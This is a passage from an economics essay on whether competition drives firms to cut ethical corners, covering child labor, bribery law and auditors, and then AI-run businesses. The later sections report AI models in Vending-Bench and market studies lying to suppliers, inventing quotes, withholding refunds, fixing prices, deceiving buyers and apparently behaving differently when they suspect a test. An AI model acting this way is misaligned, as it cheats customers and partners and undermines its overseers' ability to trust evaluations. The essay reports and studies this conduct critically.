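where S is what the misconduct saves in a month, p is the chance of being caught in that month, and F is the penalty. A shoemaker who saves $1,000 a month by hiring children and has a 2 percent monthly chance of being caught will stop only if the penalty is above $50,000. An owner who would give up $600 a month to avoid child labor needs less discouragement, and will stop if the penalty is above $20,000.

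But a shop with $10,000 in assets can't pay $50,000, so its owner can lose only $10,000, or an average of $200 a month, however large the fine is. To remove the cost advantage, the government would have to raise the monthly chance of catching the owner above 10 percent. At 10 percent, an owner who kept hiring children would have about a 72 percent chance of being caught within a year.

Governments can also imprison owners or close their shops. Closure is a weak threat where competition has already removed most of the profit. Once every shop in the district employs children and shoes sell for $9.05, an owner who keeps employing children until inspectors close the shop will last about 50 months on average and earn about $52,500. An owner who switches to adult workers will earn $50 a month and need more than 87 years to make as much. If shoes sold for $11, an owner who employed adults would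 catch up with one who employed children in a little over six years.

### Rules that bind only some firms

Suppose a river runs through the shoe district, and a ban on child labor applies only to the fifty shops on the north bank. If the price still falls by a cent for each shop that employs children, it settles at $9.55. The northern owners earn $550 a month and the southern owners $1,550. Without a ban, everyone would have employed children and earned $1,050, so the ban in effect transfers $500 a month from each northern owner to a southern owner.

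The northern owners are worse off if the southern shops can expand, because the price will then fall further and work, including the children's jobs, will move south. A ban covering both banks would prevent this and leave every owner with the same $1,050. An owner with scruples could therefore reasonably campaign for a ban across the whole district but against one on the north bank alone.

### American anti-bribery law

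For about twenty years, American companies faced a stricter law against foreign bribery than most of their foreign competitors did. The Foreign Corrupt Practices Act of 1977 made it a crime for American companies to bribe foreign officials for business, while other governments mostly tolerated the practice and Germany let companies deduct such bribes from their taxable income. American companies complained, and their government pressed other rich countries to adopt similar laws. Those countries agreed to do so in a 1997 convention, though many have enforced it weakly.

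President Trump revived the complaint in February 2025. His order, *Pausing Foreign Corrupt Practices Act Enforcement* (White House, 2025), describes enforcement as harmful to "American economic competitiveness." In it, he directed the attorney general to review the policy for 180 days and to open no new cases in that time, apart from individual exceptions. "It's going to mean a lot more business for America," Trump told reporters (The Washington Times, 2025).

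The pause ended after four months, when the U.S. Department of Justice's *Guidelines for Investigations and Enforcement of the Foreign Corrupt Practices Act (FCPA)* (2025) set new priorities. Prosecutors were to concentrate on bribery that involves drug cartels, threatens national security or deprives identifiable American companies of business, and to leave routine business courtesies alone. The department also acknowledged that companies that pay bribes can put law-abiding rivals "at a serious economic disadvantage." It added in a footnote that the largest cases had overwhelmingly been against foreign companies, which are subject to the law if, for example, they sell shares in the United States. That weakens the case for the pause, since the law was already restraining some of the rivals that American companies feared.

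The order and the guidelines both rely on something like Shleifer's mechanism, but the order points toward letting American companies do more of what their rivals do, while the guidelines point toward punishing the rivals. Suppose an American company and a foreign one are equally likely to win a contract that would bring $10 million in profit. If neither pays a bribe, each can expect $5 million on average. If only the foreign company pays, it wins. If both pay, each has a reason to outbid the other until the official has collected most of the $10 million, which leaves the American company with an even chance of a small profit.

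Real bribes are often much smaller. Morrison Foerster's *Top 10 International Anti-Corruption Developments for September 2026* (2026) describes a trader at the oil company Vitol who conspired to pay more than $1 million for contracts worth over $500 million. An American company that paid bribes at those prices could profit at the expense of the public in the official's country. The case also shows how hard the deterrence condition is to satisfy. Vitol paid more than $135 million to settle this and related conduct. If the contracts earned a tenth of their value, or $50 million, a $135 million penalty would deter the company only if it expected at least a 37 percent chance of being caught.

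That chance has probably fallen. The Justice Department brought seven cases in 2025, two of them against companies. WilmerHale's *FCPA Year in Review* calls this the lowest level since the law firm began counting in 2010. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which brings civil cases under the same law, listed none for the first time since 1999, as Jaeger reported in Compliance Week. It had brought none in 2026 by mid-July, according to Arnold & Porter's *Global Anti-Corruption Insights* (2026). Mondaq's *Anticorruption Enforcement and the FCPA*, a preview of 2026, put the Justice Department's specialist unit at roughly a dozen prosecutors. Three more announced in June that they were leaving, though the department was advertising for replacements.

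Enforcement has not stopped, however. Miller & Chevalier's *FCPA Summer Review 2026* (2026) reports that the department reached a three-year deferred prosecution agreement with Scoular, a Nebraska agricultural company. Morrison Foerster's *Top 10 International Anti-Corruption Developments for October 2026* (2026) reports that two former executives pleaded guilty that month and a judge upheld a banker's conviction. These cases are weak evidence of the risk a company runs by paying a bribe today. One of the executives had worked for a firm that settled its own case in 2012, and the other had helped bribe an official over a contract awarded in 2008.

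The department has also tried to drop some prosecutions. In May 2026 it asked a judge to dismiss charges against the Indian billionaire Gautam Adani and others over an alleged $265 million scheme to bribe Indian officials for solar energy contracts. It argued that India was better placed to handle the matter. The judge dismissed fraud charges against some defendants in August, but in September he again refused to drop the bribery charges against others. The department then asked an appeals court to overrule him.

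Nobody knows whether American companies have paid more bribes since the pause, and the fall in prosecutions can't settle the question.

Other governments have been tightening their rules. A German bill introduced in April 2026 would raise the maximum corporate fine for an intentional offense by a manager from €10 million to €40 million, and the European Union adopted common minimum standards for corruption penalties the same month. China is considering a law that would punish its own companies for bribing officials abroad, according to Compliance Week's *China’s draft Anti-Cross-Border Corruption Law adds compliance burden on foreign companies* (2026). Enforcement is far from certain, but it would give American companies less reason to complain about unequal treatment.

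Another way to cover every rival is to punish the official, who then can't safely take a bribe from anyone. The Foreign Extortion Prevention Act of 2023 allows American prosecutors to do this. They announced the first case in November 2026, against a former Honduran consul general in Atlanta. WilmerHale's *DOJ Announces First Enforcement of the Foreign Extortion Prevention Act* (2026) explains that prosecutors allege she took bribes from a Tennessee company to give its clients consulate appointments before other people. Prosecutors have not publicly charged the company. She was easy to arrest because she was in Atlanta, but a customs officer who waives tariffs for bribes in his own country has much less to fear from an American court.

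### India's ban on child labor

A penalty too small to stop employers from hiring children can still lower children's wages. Suppose a factory owner would pay a child $2 a day, but a new ban adds an expected 50 cents a day per child in fines or bribes to inspectors. If adults can do the same work, the owner will hire children only at $1.50 or less. Suppose also that a family needs $10 a day, the parents earn $8, and one child works. The child's lower wage leaves the family 50 cents short, so the parents send a second child to work, and the ban increases child labor.

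A much stronger ban would have the opposite effect. If an employer expected to lose more than $2 a day, no child would be worth hiring at any wage. With no children to compete against, adults might earn enough to support their families, as in Basu and Van's town.

Bharadwaj, Lakdawala and Li (2015), in *Perverse Consequences of Well-Intentioned Regulation*, found signs of the first outcome in India. A 1986 law banned the employment of children under 14 in listed occupations and industries, including mining, construction and match-making. It largely exempted farms and let families employ their own children. Employers who broke the law risked a fine of 10,000 to 20,000 rupees, at least three months in prison, or both.

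The risk of punishment seems to have been small. Inspection figures for the first years of the ban are scarce, but between 2002 and 2008 inspectors made more than 3 million visits and found about 163,000 violations, and only about 8,700 cases ended in a conviction. With one conviction for every 19 violations, even the maximum fine would average about 1,100 rupees per violation found. Employers also had cheaper ways to avoid punishment. A newspaper reported in 1994 that a false certificate putting a child's age above 14 cost 100 rupees, and some factories later paid adults to take work home for their children, which the law allowed.

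After the ban, children just under 14 became 2.6 percentage points more likely to work relative to those just over 14. But employment in the two groups might have diverged without the ban, so Bharadwaj and colleagues preferred to compare children aged 10 to 13 according to the ages of their siblings. A child with a sibling under 14 came from a family more likely to lose income when the wages of banned children fell. After the ban, such a child was 0.9 points more likely to work than one whose sibling was over 14, an increase of about 8 percent on the rate before the ban.

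Other results fit the explanation. Children's wages fell relative to adults', and the rise in children's work was concentrated among poorer families. The rise was also larger in states where the banned industries employed more people and where inspections were more likely. The link with inspections suggests that a little more enforcement increased children's work. The published version, *Perverse Consequences of Well Intentioned Regulation* (2020), reached the same conclusion about work and wages.

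Child labor was falling throughout India in these years, so the ban appears to have slowed the decline rather than reversed it. The surveys recorded whether children worked but not for how long. Much of the extra work may have been on farms or in family businesses, where it was legal. Wages could also have fallen partly because the children who stayed in paid work were less productive than those who left.

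The evidence from India strongly supports Shleifer's doubts about weak states, but for a reason he didn't give. He expected the law to fail because employers compete to cut costs. In India, families' poverty was much of the reason it failed, and would have been even if employers had not been competing for sales.

### Auditors paid by the firms they inspect

Enforcement also depends on someone reporting honestly on what a firm does, and that person may face competition too. In the Indian state of Gujarat, polluting factories had to hire a private auditor to measure their emissions and report to the regulator. Each factory chose and paid its own auditor. An auditor who reported a violation could expect to lose the client to a more lenient one, much as a strict garage in New York loses drivers.

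In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues worked with the regulator to change this arrangement at a randomly chosen group of about half of the 473 factories. The regulator assigned each factory in this group an auditor, who received a fixed fee from a central fund. Engineers repeated some of the auditors' measurements to check them, and in the second year auditors earned more if their readings were accurate.

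Under the old system, auditors reported that 7 percent of factories exceeded the limit for particulates (soot and dust), but independent measurements put the true share at 59 percent. Under the new system, auditors were about 80 percent less likely to pass a reading that exceeded the limit. Auditors who worked under both systems at once reported far more honestly when the factory wasn't choosing them. The factories also cut their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations on average, with most of the reduction at the dirtiest ones.

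The experiment changed several things at once, so it can't show how much each contributed. Still, it is unusually direct evidence that competition for clients had been corrupting the auditors, and that a regulator could remove the pressure without finding more honest auditors. Gujarat already had the limits, the auditors and the power to punish, but it had lacked reliable information.

### Garment factories after Rana Plaza

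On April 23, 2013, cracks appeared in Rana Plaza, an eight-story building near Dhaka that housed several garment factories. A bank on a lower floor kept its staff away the next day, but factory managers ordered their workers back in. The building collapsed that morning, killing more than 1,100 people. Private auditors had visited at least one of its factories, but such audits did not normally test whether a building was structurally sound.

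Bangladesh had building and safety laws that it rarely enforced. Within weeks of the Rana Plaza factory collapse in 2013, international unions and clothing brands signed the Accord on Fire and Building Safety, which more than 200 brands eventually joined. It covered about 1,600 factories and two million workers. Independent engineers inspected the factories and published what they found. If an owner refused to make repairs, every brand in the agreement had to stop buying from the factory. The brands also had to make sure that suppliers could afford the work. Unions could take a brand to binding arbitration and did so twice. One of those cases ended in 2018 with the brand agreeing to pay $2.3 million.

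The Accord solved the shoemaker's two problems fairly well. Even an owner with few assets could lose nearly all of the factory's customers, and most rivals for the same orders had to make the same repairs. Within about six years, factories had fixed roughly nine in ten of the hazards found in the first inspections, including missing fire doors and overloaded columns. Those figures come from the Accord's own inspectors and have no comparison group, but it's hard to believe that so many owners would have paid for the repairs unprompted.

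Experimental evidence comes from a parallel program run by mostly North American brands. Boudreau (2024), in *Multinational Enforcement of Labor Law*, persuaded them to enforce a Bangladeshi law on safety committees at a random selection of 84 suppliers. Compliance and some measures of safety improved, with no sign of harm to the factories' business. But safety committees are cheap, so the result may not hold for expensive changes such as rewiring a factory.

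Cost pressure also persisted. Anner (2018), in *Binding Power*, calculated that the prices brands paid Bangladeshi factories had fallen by 13 percent since the collapse. An owner who has paid for fire doors and now earns less on each shirt has a reason to save money on something the engineers don't inspect, such as overtime pay. The agreement protected only people who made clothes for its members. In 2021 a fire outside Dhaka killed more than 50 people, many of them children, at a food and drink factory that supplied none of those members.

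### When a weak state can win

Shleifer wrote that regulators' likely defeat by competition is "partly why" corruption and child labor remain so common. But a practice can also be hard to punish because it is common. Suppose the courts in the shoe district can convict two owners a month and take $10,000 from each. If all hundred owners employ children, each has a 2 percent chance of conviction and expects to lose $200 a month, far less than the $1,000 that child labor saves. If only ten do, and inspectors can find them, each has a 20 percent chance and expects to lose $2,000. The expected loss equals the savings when twenty owners employ children, so the threat of conviction makes child labor unprofitable only when fewer than twenty do.

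A government that faces too many violators to deter at once can try enforcing the law one street at a time. If it announces that it will prosecute only the fifteen shops on Mill Street, each shop faces an expected loss of about $1,330 a month and has reason to stop breaking the law. The courts can then move to the next street, as long as everyone believes that any Mill Street owner who starts again will be prosecuted first.

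More inspections alone may achieve little. *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (2018) describes an experiment that Duflo and colleagues ran alongside the one on auditors. They arranged for Gujarat's regulator to inspect a random group of factories about twice as often. Inspectors found more violations, but average pollution hardly changed. The regulator reserved its heavy penalties for extreme polluters, most of which it had already been inspecting.

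Shleifer's pessimism therefore seems right when a practice is already widespread and the government spreads its few inspectors thinly, but too sweeping about weak states in general. Enforcing the law street by street still hurts the owners on Mill Street. After they give up child labor, shoes sell for $9.20, so each of the fifteen earns $200 a month while the other eighty-five owners earn $1,200. If the courts take too long to reach the next street, some of the fifteen may go out of business before the price recovers.

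## What pushes an AI-run firm to cut ethical corners

AI-run firms already exist, though the best-known ones are experiments that have struggled to make money. Andon Labs, a company that tests AI systems by giving them businesses to run, began with vending machines. Its *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) counted seven machines in the offices of AI and related companies, with more than $14,000 in sales. The company has since opened a shop in San Francisco and a café in Stockholm.

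KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco* reported that the owners gave the shop's AI manager, Luna, a three-year lease, $100,000 and the goal of turning a profit. Luna handles hiring, stock, prices and suppliers, according to Axios' *We visited San Francisco's AI-run store so you don't have to* (2026). Fortune (2026) reported that the café's AI manager advertised for a barista, interviewed applicants by phone and made offers. People still do the physical work, and Andon Labs formally employs the shop's staff.

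Luna has placed large, unnecessary orders and made mistakes with employees' schedules. Andon Labs' co-founder Lukas Petersson said in the talk *Vending-Bench* (2026) that the café lost money for several months under Google's Gemini. The company then put OpenAI's GPT in charge.

### A manager with no income

Shleifer's income channel depends on competition making owners poorer. An AI manager has no household to support and earns nothing whether the shop makes $2,000 a month or $500, so the channel does not apply to it directly. Dewatripont and Tirole's fixed ethical weight may therefore describe an AI manager better than it describes most shopkeepers.

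The argument about managers' pay implies that a manager who receives no share of the profit should refuse to do any harm for it. An AI manager pursues profit anyway because its developer trained it to follow instructions and its owner instructs it to seek profit. The wording of those instructions has much of the effect on an AI manager that a bonus has on a human one.

The income channel can still operate through the firm's owner. Suppose a woman who lives on the profits of an AI-run workshop has told the AI never to use subcontractors that employ children. When the price of shoes falls from $11 to $9.50, her monthly income falls from $2,000 to $500, and she may delete that instruction. She will probably find this easier than hiring a child herself, since she never has to see who makes the shoes.

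The survival channel works the same way whoever manages the shop.

The weight an AI gives to ethics may change when money is short. Language models learn from text written by people, including people in financial trouble, and might imitate what those people do. A tester could check this by giving a model the same decision twice, once with $10,000 in the bank and once with $50.

### The same manager in every shop

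If each of a hundred human shop owners in a district has a 5 percent chance of not minding child labor, the district will almost certainly have a few owners who don't mind, but almost never a hundred. Now suppose all hundred shops use one AI model with the same instructions, and there is a 5 percent chance that its developer has produced a model that will use child labor even if no competitor does. Then there is a 5 percent chance that every shop will use child labor without a competitor doing so first, and a 95 percent chance that none will. The average number of shops that would do so is five in both districts, but the AI-run shops all behave the same way, and competition doesn't determine whether they behave well or badly.

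Real copies would differ somewhat more than this. Language models choose their words partly at random, and owners can give them different instructions. Some models also follow bad instructions more readily than others. Anthropic says its Claude model Mythos 5.1 is less honest under pressure than other recent Claude models and more often follows instructions to lie.

A developer can also change every copy of a model at once. The article *Anthropic Opus 4.8 Leaps Forward* reports that Anthropic dropped training in business skills and resistance to hostile AI agents, which it had used for Claude Opus 4.7, after finding that this training had contributed to dishonesty. To get the same improvement from ninety shoemakers, a reformer would have to persuade them one by one. But a new release can also undo the improvement. Less than two weeks after reporting that Opus 4.8 behaved better than its predecessors,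 Andon Labs described the next model it tested, Claude Fable 5, as "a step back toward the earlier models."

### Replacing a scrupulous manager

Competition can take a long time to close a scrupulous firm. A shoe workshop with $10,000 in savings that loses $250 a month can last more than three years. An owner who wants a less scrupulous manager can replace the current one before then, and if the manager is an AI, the owner doesn't have to advertise the job or train a newcomer. The selection that Alchian described among firms can therefore act on AI managers without the firm closing.

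Competition will favor misconduct only if misconduct is profitable. Andon Labs replaced Gemini at the café partly because the model had agreed to give a customer a 99 percent discount. Petersson said GPT was much harder to manipulate, although it also turned away an influencer who offered to advertise the café to 17,000 followers in return for something free. In an earlier experiment in the Wall Street Journal's newsroom, journalists talked an AI into giving away snacks and a PlayStation 5, according to Il Sole 24 Ore.

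An owner who replaces a manager with one that is harder to fool may also get one that is less honest, even if the owner doesn't want that. Anthropic found that training meant to make Opus 4.7 better at business and harder to exploit also made it less honest.

### Twenty agents and an arithmetic test

In *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*, Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues (2026) showed that selection can produce this kind of side effect even when no agent has a motive to cut corners. They created populations of 20 AI agents, all copies of Claude Sonnet 4.6, the model that Il Sole 24 Ore says runs Luna. The agents differed only in their standing instructions. In each of 25 rounds, every agent had to multiply two pairs of five-digit numbers and subtract one product from the other.

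Each agent started with 1,000 units of currency and received 100 for any answer, right or wrong. In one market, a wrong answer cost 500 units. In another, wrong answers cost nothing, but agents paid one unit for every token (piece of a word) they wrote. When an agent went bankrupt, a new one replaced it, using reworded instructions from one of the five most profitable survivors. In a comparison group without payments, the experimenters removed two random agents each round and replaced them with new ones, using reworded instructions from other randomly chosen agents.

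| What cost the agents money | Correct answers, first round | Correct answers, last round | Tokens per answer, first round | Tokens per answer, last round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers | 37% | 94% | 312 | 443 |
| Tokens | 37% | 10% | 309 | 160 |
| Nothing | 38% | 67% | 310 | 383 |

The agents had no information about the payment rules, no feedback and no memory of earlier rounds. The model that reworded their instructions had no information about the rules either. But an agent that wrote 309 tokens in a market that charged for them lost 209 units per round and went bankrupt in the fifth round. Instructions such as "You are a silent calculator" and "Do not write a single word" survived. Language models do arithmetic better when they write out the steps, so accuracy collapsed along with the token count. In eight of the ten runs of this market, all the final agents descended from one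 original agent.

The rewording is unlikely to have caused the collapse, because accuracy in the comparison group rose slightly, by an amount that could be due to chance.

The market that charged for tokens resembles one in which customers can't tell good work from bad, a condition Shleifer's argument needs. When wrong answers were expensive, the same process of bankruptcy and copying raised accuracy to 94 percent. Pilgrim and colleagues emphasize that the token market put no price on accuracy. A shoe company that kept copying its cheapest purchasing agents might likewise end up with agents that never check workers' ages, simply because checking takes tokens.

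However, careless arithmetic is very different from child labor, and the experiment used only one model. The agents also did not compete for customers, and no agent's pay depended on what the others did, so a monopolist that kept copying its cheapest agents could get the same result. The experiment is good evidence that selection can worsen conduct without anyone intending it, but it doesn't show that more rivals make the problem worse.

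Owners may also notice how the AI systems they copy behave. Maarten Boudry, one of the skeptics whom Pilgrim and colleagues cite, has called evolvable AI "domesticated, not feral." Few owners would keep a calculator that is wrong nine times out of ten, but they are less likely to notice that a purchasing agent has stopped checking workers' ages, especially if its costs are low.

Selection does not always favor selfishness. Pilgrim and colleagues describe an experiment by Aron Vallinder and Edward Hughes in which agents played a game about donating to one another, and the most successful half survived in each of ten generations. Cooperation increased among agents built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet but decreased among those built on GPT-4o. The agents knew the rules and could plan, so selection was not the only influence on their behavior.

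### Training a model to win sales

Training an AI manager to compete can make it less honest. In a 2025 experiment that Pilgrim and colleagues cite, Batu El and James Zou trained language models to win over audiences in simulated sales, elections and social media. They called the result "Moloch's Bargain." Models that increased their sales by 6.3 percent also produced 14 percent more deceptive marketing. On social media, a 7.5 percent gain in engagement came with 188.6 percent more disinformation. The models became less truthful even when explicitly instructed to stay truthful.

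In Shleifer's account, an owner hires children while still disapproving of child labor. Tuning a model on its sales changes the model's inclinations, which is closer to the old complaint that markets damage people's values. A human salesperson may also learn to exaggerate after seeing what sells, but has other experiences to draw on, while a company can train a model almost entirely on what sold.

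Deceptive marketing raises a firm's revenue rather than lowering its costs, but it can put the same pressure on honest rivals. Tests with simulated customers are weak evidence of how profitable it would be in practice, because real customers may discover that a product doesn't match its description and stop buying from the firm.

Agents can also drift toward deception by rewriting their own instructions. In a study by Zonghao Ying and colleagues, which Pilgrim and colleagues also describe, agents bid for contracts, reflected on the results and revised their instructions. They began to misrepresent their abilities, which won them more contracts.

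### Competing vending machines

Andon Labs' simulation Vending-Bench is closer to the shoe district, because the models in it can lie, undercut one another and refuse to pay what they owe. Each model runs a vending machine for a simulated year, which involves finding suppliers, negotiating by email, setting prices and handling refund requests. In a version called Arena, several models run competing machines and can trade with and write to each other. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that customers in Arena almost always buy the cheapest option.

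Refusing refunds and lying to suppliers are both unethical practices that can save money. According to Claude World's summary of Andon Labs' report on Claude Opus 4.6, the model got a 40 percent price cut by telling a supplier it was a loyal customer that ordered "exclusively from you," when it had been buying from the supplier's competitors.

If this sort of misconduct decided who won, the least scrupulous models should have earned the most. In several rounds they did not.

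| Arena round | Earned more | Conduct | Earned less | Conduct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| By May 2026 | GPT-5.5 | Refunded every customer and quoted suppliers' real prices | Claude Opus 4.7 | Paid no refunds and invented suppliers' quotes |
| June 2026 | GPT-5.5 | Rejected every offer to fix prices | Claude Fable 5 | Proposed fixing prices |
| July 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | Paid $655 in refunds | Claude Opus 5 | Paid $8.54 in refunds and invented suppliers' quotes |

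One result points the other way. Andon Labs found none of the earlier Claude models' deception in Opus 4.8, which lost to both Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5. But Opus 4.8 also sent fraudulent suppliers about thirty times as much money as Opus 4.7 did, and often left its machine mostly empty. Honesty doesn't explain why the machine was empty, but it may partly explain why Opus 4.7 negotiated supplier prices about half as high as those Opus 4.8 accepted, since some of that discount may have come from invented quotes.

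Refunds in the July round were small relative to final balances, which suggests why a model that paid them could still win. TechFeed reports final balances of about $7,400 for GPT-5.6 Sol, $7,000 for Opus 5 and $3,200 for Kimi K3, a Chinese model. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026) gives refund totals for six runs, which work out to about $109 per run for GPT-5.6 Sol, or 1.5 percent of its final balance. Opus 5 paid about $108 less per run but still finished about $400 behind.

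GPT-5.6 Sol seems to have been able to afford its refunds because it ran the business better, much as a talented employer in Becker's theory can afford a prejudice. Against an equally skilled rival, $108 could have decided the round. So misconduct wasn't necessary to win, but it may still have increased profits. Andon Labs could test whether it did by having copies of a single model compete, with half of them told to pay every valid refund, an experiment nobody could run with human shopkeepers.

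None of these models was an especially good manager. Opus 5 averaged a record $11,182 in the version without competitors, but Andon Labs estimates that a strong human strategy could earn about $63,000, according to Epoch AI. The models' conduct has also changed so much between releases that the July results may not hold for newer models.

### Price-fixing weakens competition

Many of the most striking stories from Vending-Bench are about price-fixing. Opus 4.6 persuaded all three of its rivals to charge $2.50 for standard items and $3 for water. *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (Andon Labs, 2026) reports that Fable 5 was the only model that proposed fixing prices in the June rounds. Opus 4.8 accepted such offers and GPT-5.5 never did, although it had joined cartels in earlier rounds. In other business simulations, Fable 5 formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs and Opus 4.8 in 4 of 12. If the two models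 were equally prone to price-fixing, chance would produce a gap this large about one time in ten.

Price-fixing harms customers, but it doesn't lower costs, and it doesn't spread in the way Shleifer described. A shoemaker who refuses to hire children loses out when rivals hire them, but a vendor can gain by refusing to fix prices when rivals fix theirs. Suppose vendors pay $1 for a can of soda and two of them agree to charge $2. A third vendor can charge $1.90, take most of their customers and make 90 cents a can.

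Competition gives firms a motive for price-fixing. Fable 5 considered proposing it to a rival because both were "getting squeezed by penny wars." But a successful cartel removes the competitive pressure that Shleifer's argument depends on. After Opus 4.8 joined one, it raised its prices for the main drinks by about 34 percent, which left it more money for refunds.

This also changes how to interpret another result from July. TechRepublic reported that Opus 5 broke 11 truces with its rivals, compared with two for GPT-5.6 Sol and one for Kimi K3. In one case, according to TechFeed, Opus 5 abandoned an agreement with Kimi K3 and didn't tell it for a week, while both of Kimi K3's competitors undercut its prices. That was dishonest, but customers presumably got cheaper drinks. Opus 5's wholesale business was a bigger threat to them, because it offered rivals bulk discounts if they followed Opus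 5's retail prices.

### Simulated customers and real instructions

The models often knew, or at least suspected, that nobody would be hurt. Fable 5 reasoned that it could skip a refund because customers were "part of the simulation anyway." A model that thinks this way might treat real customers better, so Vending-Bench may overstate how badly it would behave in a real shop.

The error could also go in the other direction, because a model that suspects a test may behave well to pass it. In tests by the UK AI Security Institute, Opus 4.8 told real records of its use from artificial ones 79 percent of the time, according to *Anthropic Opus 4.8 Leaps Forward*. Andon Labs thought Opus 4.8 usually turned down unethical deals because it feared the consequences. An older model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, had given a different reason, that "ethics and integrity matter more than short-term gains from collusion."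 Unlike fear of consequences, that reason would still apply to a deal that no one could discover.

Anthropic's and Andon Labs' test results for Opus 5 also seem to conflict. TechFeed notes that Anthropic reported in July that Opus 5 had the lowest rate of deceptive behavior among its recent models, and that Andon Labs published much less flattering results five days later. Both could be right if the model behaves differently in an audit than in a business. Petersson thinks nobody has established whether models can tell a simulation from real business as reliably as people tell video games from life.

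Andon Labs has tried to get around the problem by starting simulations from a copy of a real business's records. Petersson said this greatly reduced the models' suspicions, at least for the first few exchanges. The company used the method to replay a listener's request to an AI-run radio station for a song associated with Nazi marches, 25 times for each of four models. Grok 4.3 played the song more than 90 percent of the time and Gemini 3.5 Flash about half the time, while Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 always refused. Playing an offensive song saves no money, so the test provides little evidence about cost-cutting, but Andon Labs could replay a refund request from the San Francisco shop in the same way.

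The instructions probably explain some of the misconduct too. The Vending-Bench prompt includes the instruction to "do whatever it takes to maximize your bank account balance." According to *Andon Labs*, a page of notes on Anthropic's safety documentation, the Arena prompt for another model, Claude Mythos Preview, included a threat to shut down underperforming agents. This threat resembles Shleifer's survival channel, except that the pressure comes from an instruction rather than a falling price.

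Petersson points out that nobody asks the models to collude or commit fraud, but the instruction to do "whatever it takes" is easy to read as permission, and honest people bluff in poker. Yet with the same goal, GPT-5.5 refunded every customer and Opus 4.7 refunded none. The instruction may have made conduct worse overall, but it can't explain such a large difference between the two models. Andon Labs could measure its effect by running the same models with instructions to make an honest profit.

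Some evidence suggests that clearer instructions help. TechRepublic describes a test of AI managers, the Manager Coercion Benchmark, in which an explicit ban on coercion reduced the worst behavior in all the models tested. But El and Zou's models became more deceptive despite instructions to be truthful, so an owner who forbids lying and then trains the manager on its sales figures may still make it lie more.

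## Whether customers, reputation and penalties restrain AI-run firms

An AI manager that earns nothing may still behave well if misconduct drives away the firm's customers, lowers its ratings or leads to fines. Researchers have begun to test this in simulated markets where AI models sell and often also buy. Most of the victims in these markets are customers, so the results are better evidence about fraud than about harm to outsiders, such as the child workers in Shleifer's shoemaking example.

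### Buyers that judge by price

A driver usually can't tell whether a rattling car needs a big repair or a small one, or which one the garage has done. Erlei and Meub (2026), in *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries*, simulated this kind of market with four sellers and four buyers, all running on OpenAI's GPT-5.1. Each buyer had an even chance of a serious problem, which cost the seller $6 to fix, or a minor one, which cost $2. A successful repair was worth $10 to the buyer, and a buyer who stayed out of the market got $1.60. Only the seller knew how serious the problem was, so a dishonest seller could do the $2 repair every time and charge for the $6 one.

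A buyer who expects sellers always to choose the cheap repair has an even chance of getting one that works. That repair is worth $5 on average, and the buyer shouldn't pay more than $3.40 for it. When buyers and sellers in an unregulated market met only once, buyers bought only from the most generous sellers. Over sixteen rounds, sellers cut their prices and most buyers took part, but the buyers seemed to consider only how low the price was, not what the seller could gain by cheating. AI sellers with no goal in their instructions chose the cheap repair for almost every serious problem, compared with 73 percent of the time for people who played sellers in an earlier experiment with nearly the same rules.

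Letting buyers recognize individual sellers from one round to the next helped surprisingly little. Sellers without a goal still cheated on 87 percent of serious problems. Sellers told to maximize their own earnings cheated on all of them, and their four buyers together earned $55 over the sixteen rounds, about half of the $102 they would have had by staying out.

Two changes did reduce how often sellers left serious problems unfixed. Sellers instructed to care only about fairness, or only about the buyer's and seller's combined earnings, left very few unfixed. In the one-round markets, a rule requiring sellers to solve the buyer's problem also ended the practice, although many sellers still overcharged. The sellers who cared about combined earnings set their prices so low that they lost about $60 as a group over sixteen rounds, which no real firm could do for long. But when buyers could see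 which repair they had received, the sellers who cared about fairness earned more than dishonest sellers did in otherwise identical markets.

Erlei and Meub gave every seller in a market the same instructions, so their results don't show that an honest seller can survive among cheats. A fair seller with three dishonest rivals might have lost most of its customers, because buyers tended to choose the seller that looked cheapest. They also used only one model and never changed the number of sellers.

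In principle, an AI could be a better ethical shopper than a person. Someone who would pay a dollar more for shoes made without child labor, but forgets about it in the shop, could instruct an AI once to apply that preference to every purchase. This is speculation, because the experiment had no outsiders for a buyer to protect. An AI buyer would also need accurate labels because, like its owner, it can't see how the shoes were made.

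### Ratings, guarantees and a price war

Ratings from earlier buyers might help when buyers can't judge a product before they pay. *Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets* (Lei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) compared ratings alone with ratings plus a voluntary guarantee. Ten sellers and ten buyers, all running on the older model GPT-4o, traded for ten rounds, and the researchers ran each version five times.

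A good product cost $4 to make and sold for $8. A poor one cost $2, so a seller who passed it off as good made a profit of $6 instead of $4. A seller who offered the guarantee put down an $8 deposit, and a cheated buyer could pay $1 to challenge the sale and collect the deposit. Cheating under the guarantee therefore earns 6 − 8p dollars on average, where p is the chance that the buyer challenges the sale. This is less than the $4 profit from selling honestly if p is above 1/4.

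In three more pairs of markets, the researchers posted a message telling the sellers about higher platform fees, a price war or an urgent debt. The table shows the average number of deceptive sales in each run.

| Message to sellers | Ratings only | Ratings and guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| None | 45.8 | 14.0 |
| Higher platform fees | 7.4 | 0.0 |
| Price war | 9.8 | 8.0 |
| Urgent debt | 9.6 | 1.0 |

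The guarantee prevented more than two thirds of the deception in the market without a message, but less than a fifth in the price war. Lei and colleagues suggest that guarantees are weakest when pressure squeezes profit margins. If so, guarantees may offer customers little protection in the kind of market Shleifer describes.

However, no margins shrank in this experiment. The platform set all the prices, so the "price war" was only a message that competitors had cut theirs by 18 to 25 percent, and any reaction from the sellers was to that message. With five runs and widely varying results, the small difference between 9.8 and 8.0 is weak evidence, and the guarantee may have worked better or worse than it appears. The first row is also hard to compare with the others because sellers could message one another in the pressure runs but apparently not in the first pair.

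The experiment was also a poor test of ratings. Buyers had so much money that they bought everything on offer, so a bad rating never lost a seller a sale. A seller interested only in profit should therefore have cheated every time in the ratings-only market. GPT-4o cheated in about 13 percent of sales, which suggests that something other than the incentives restrained it.

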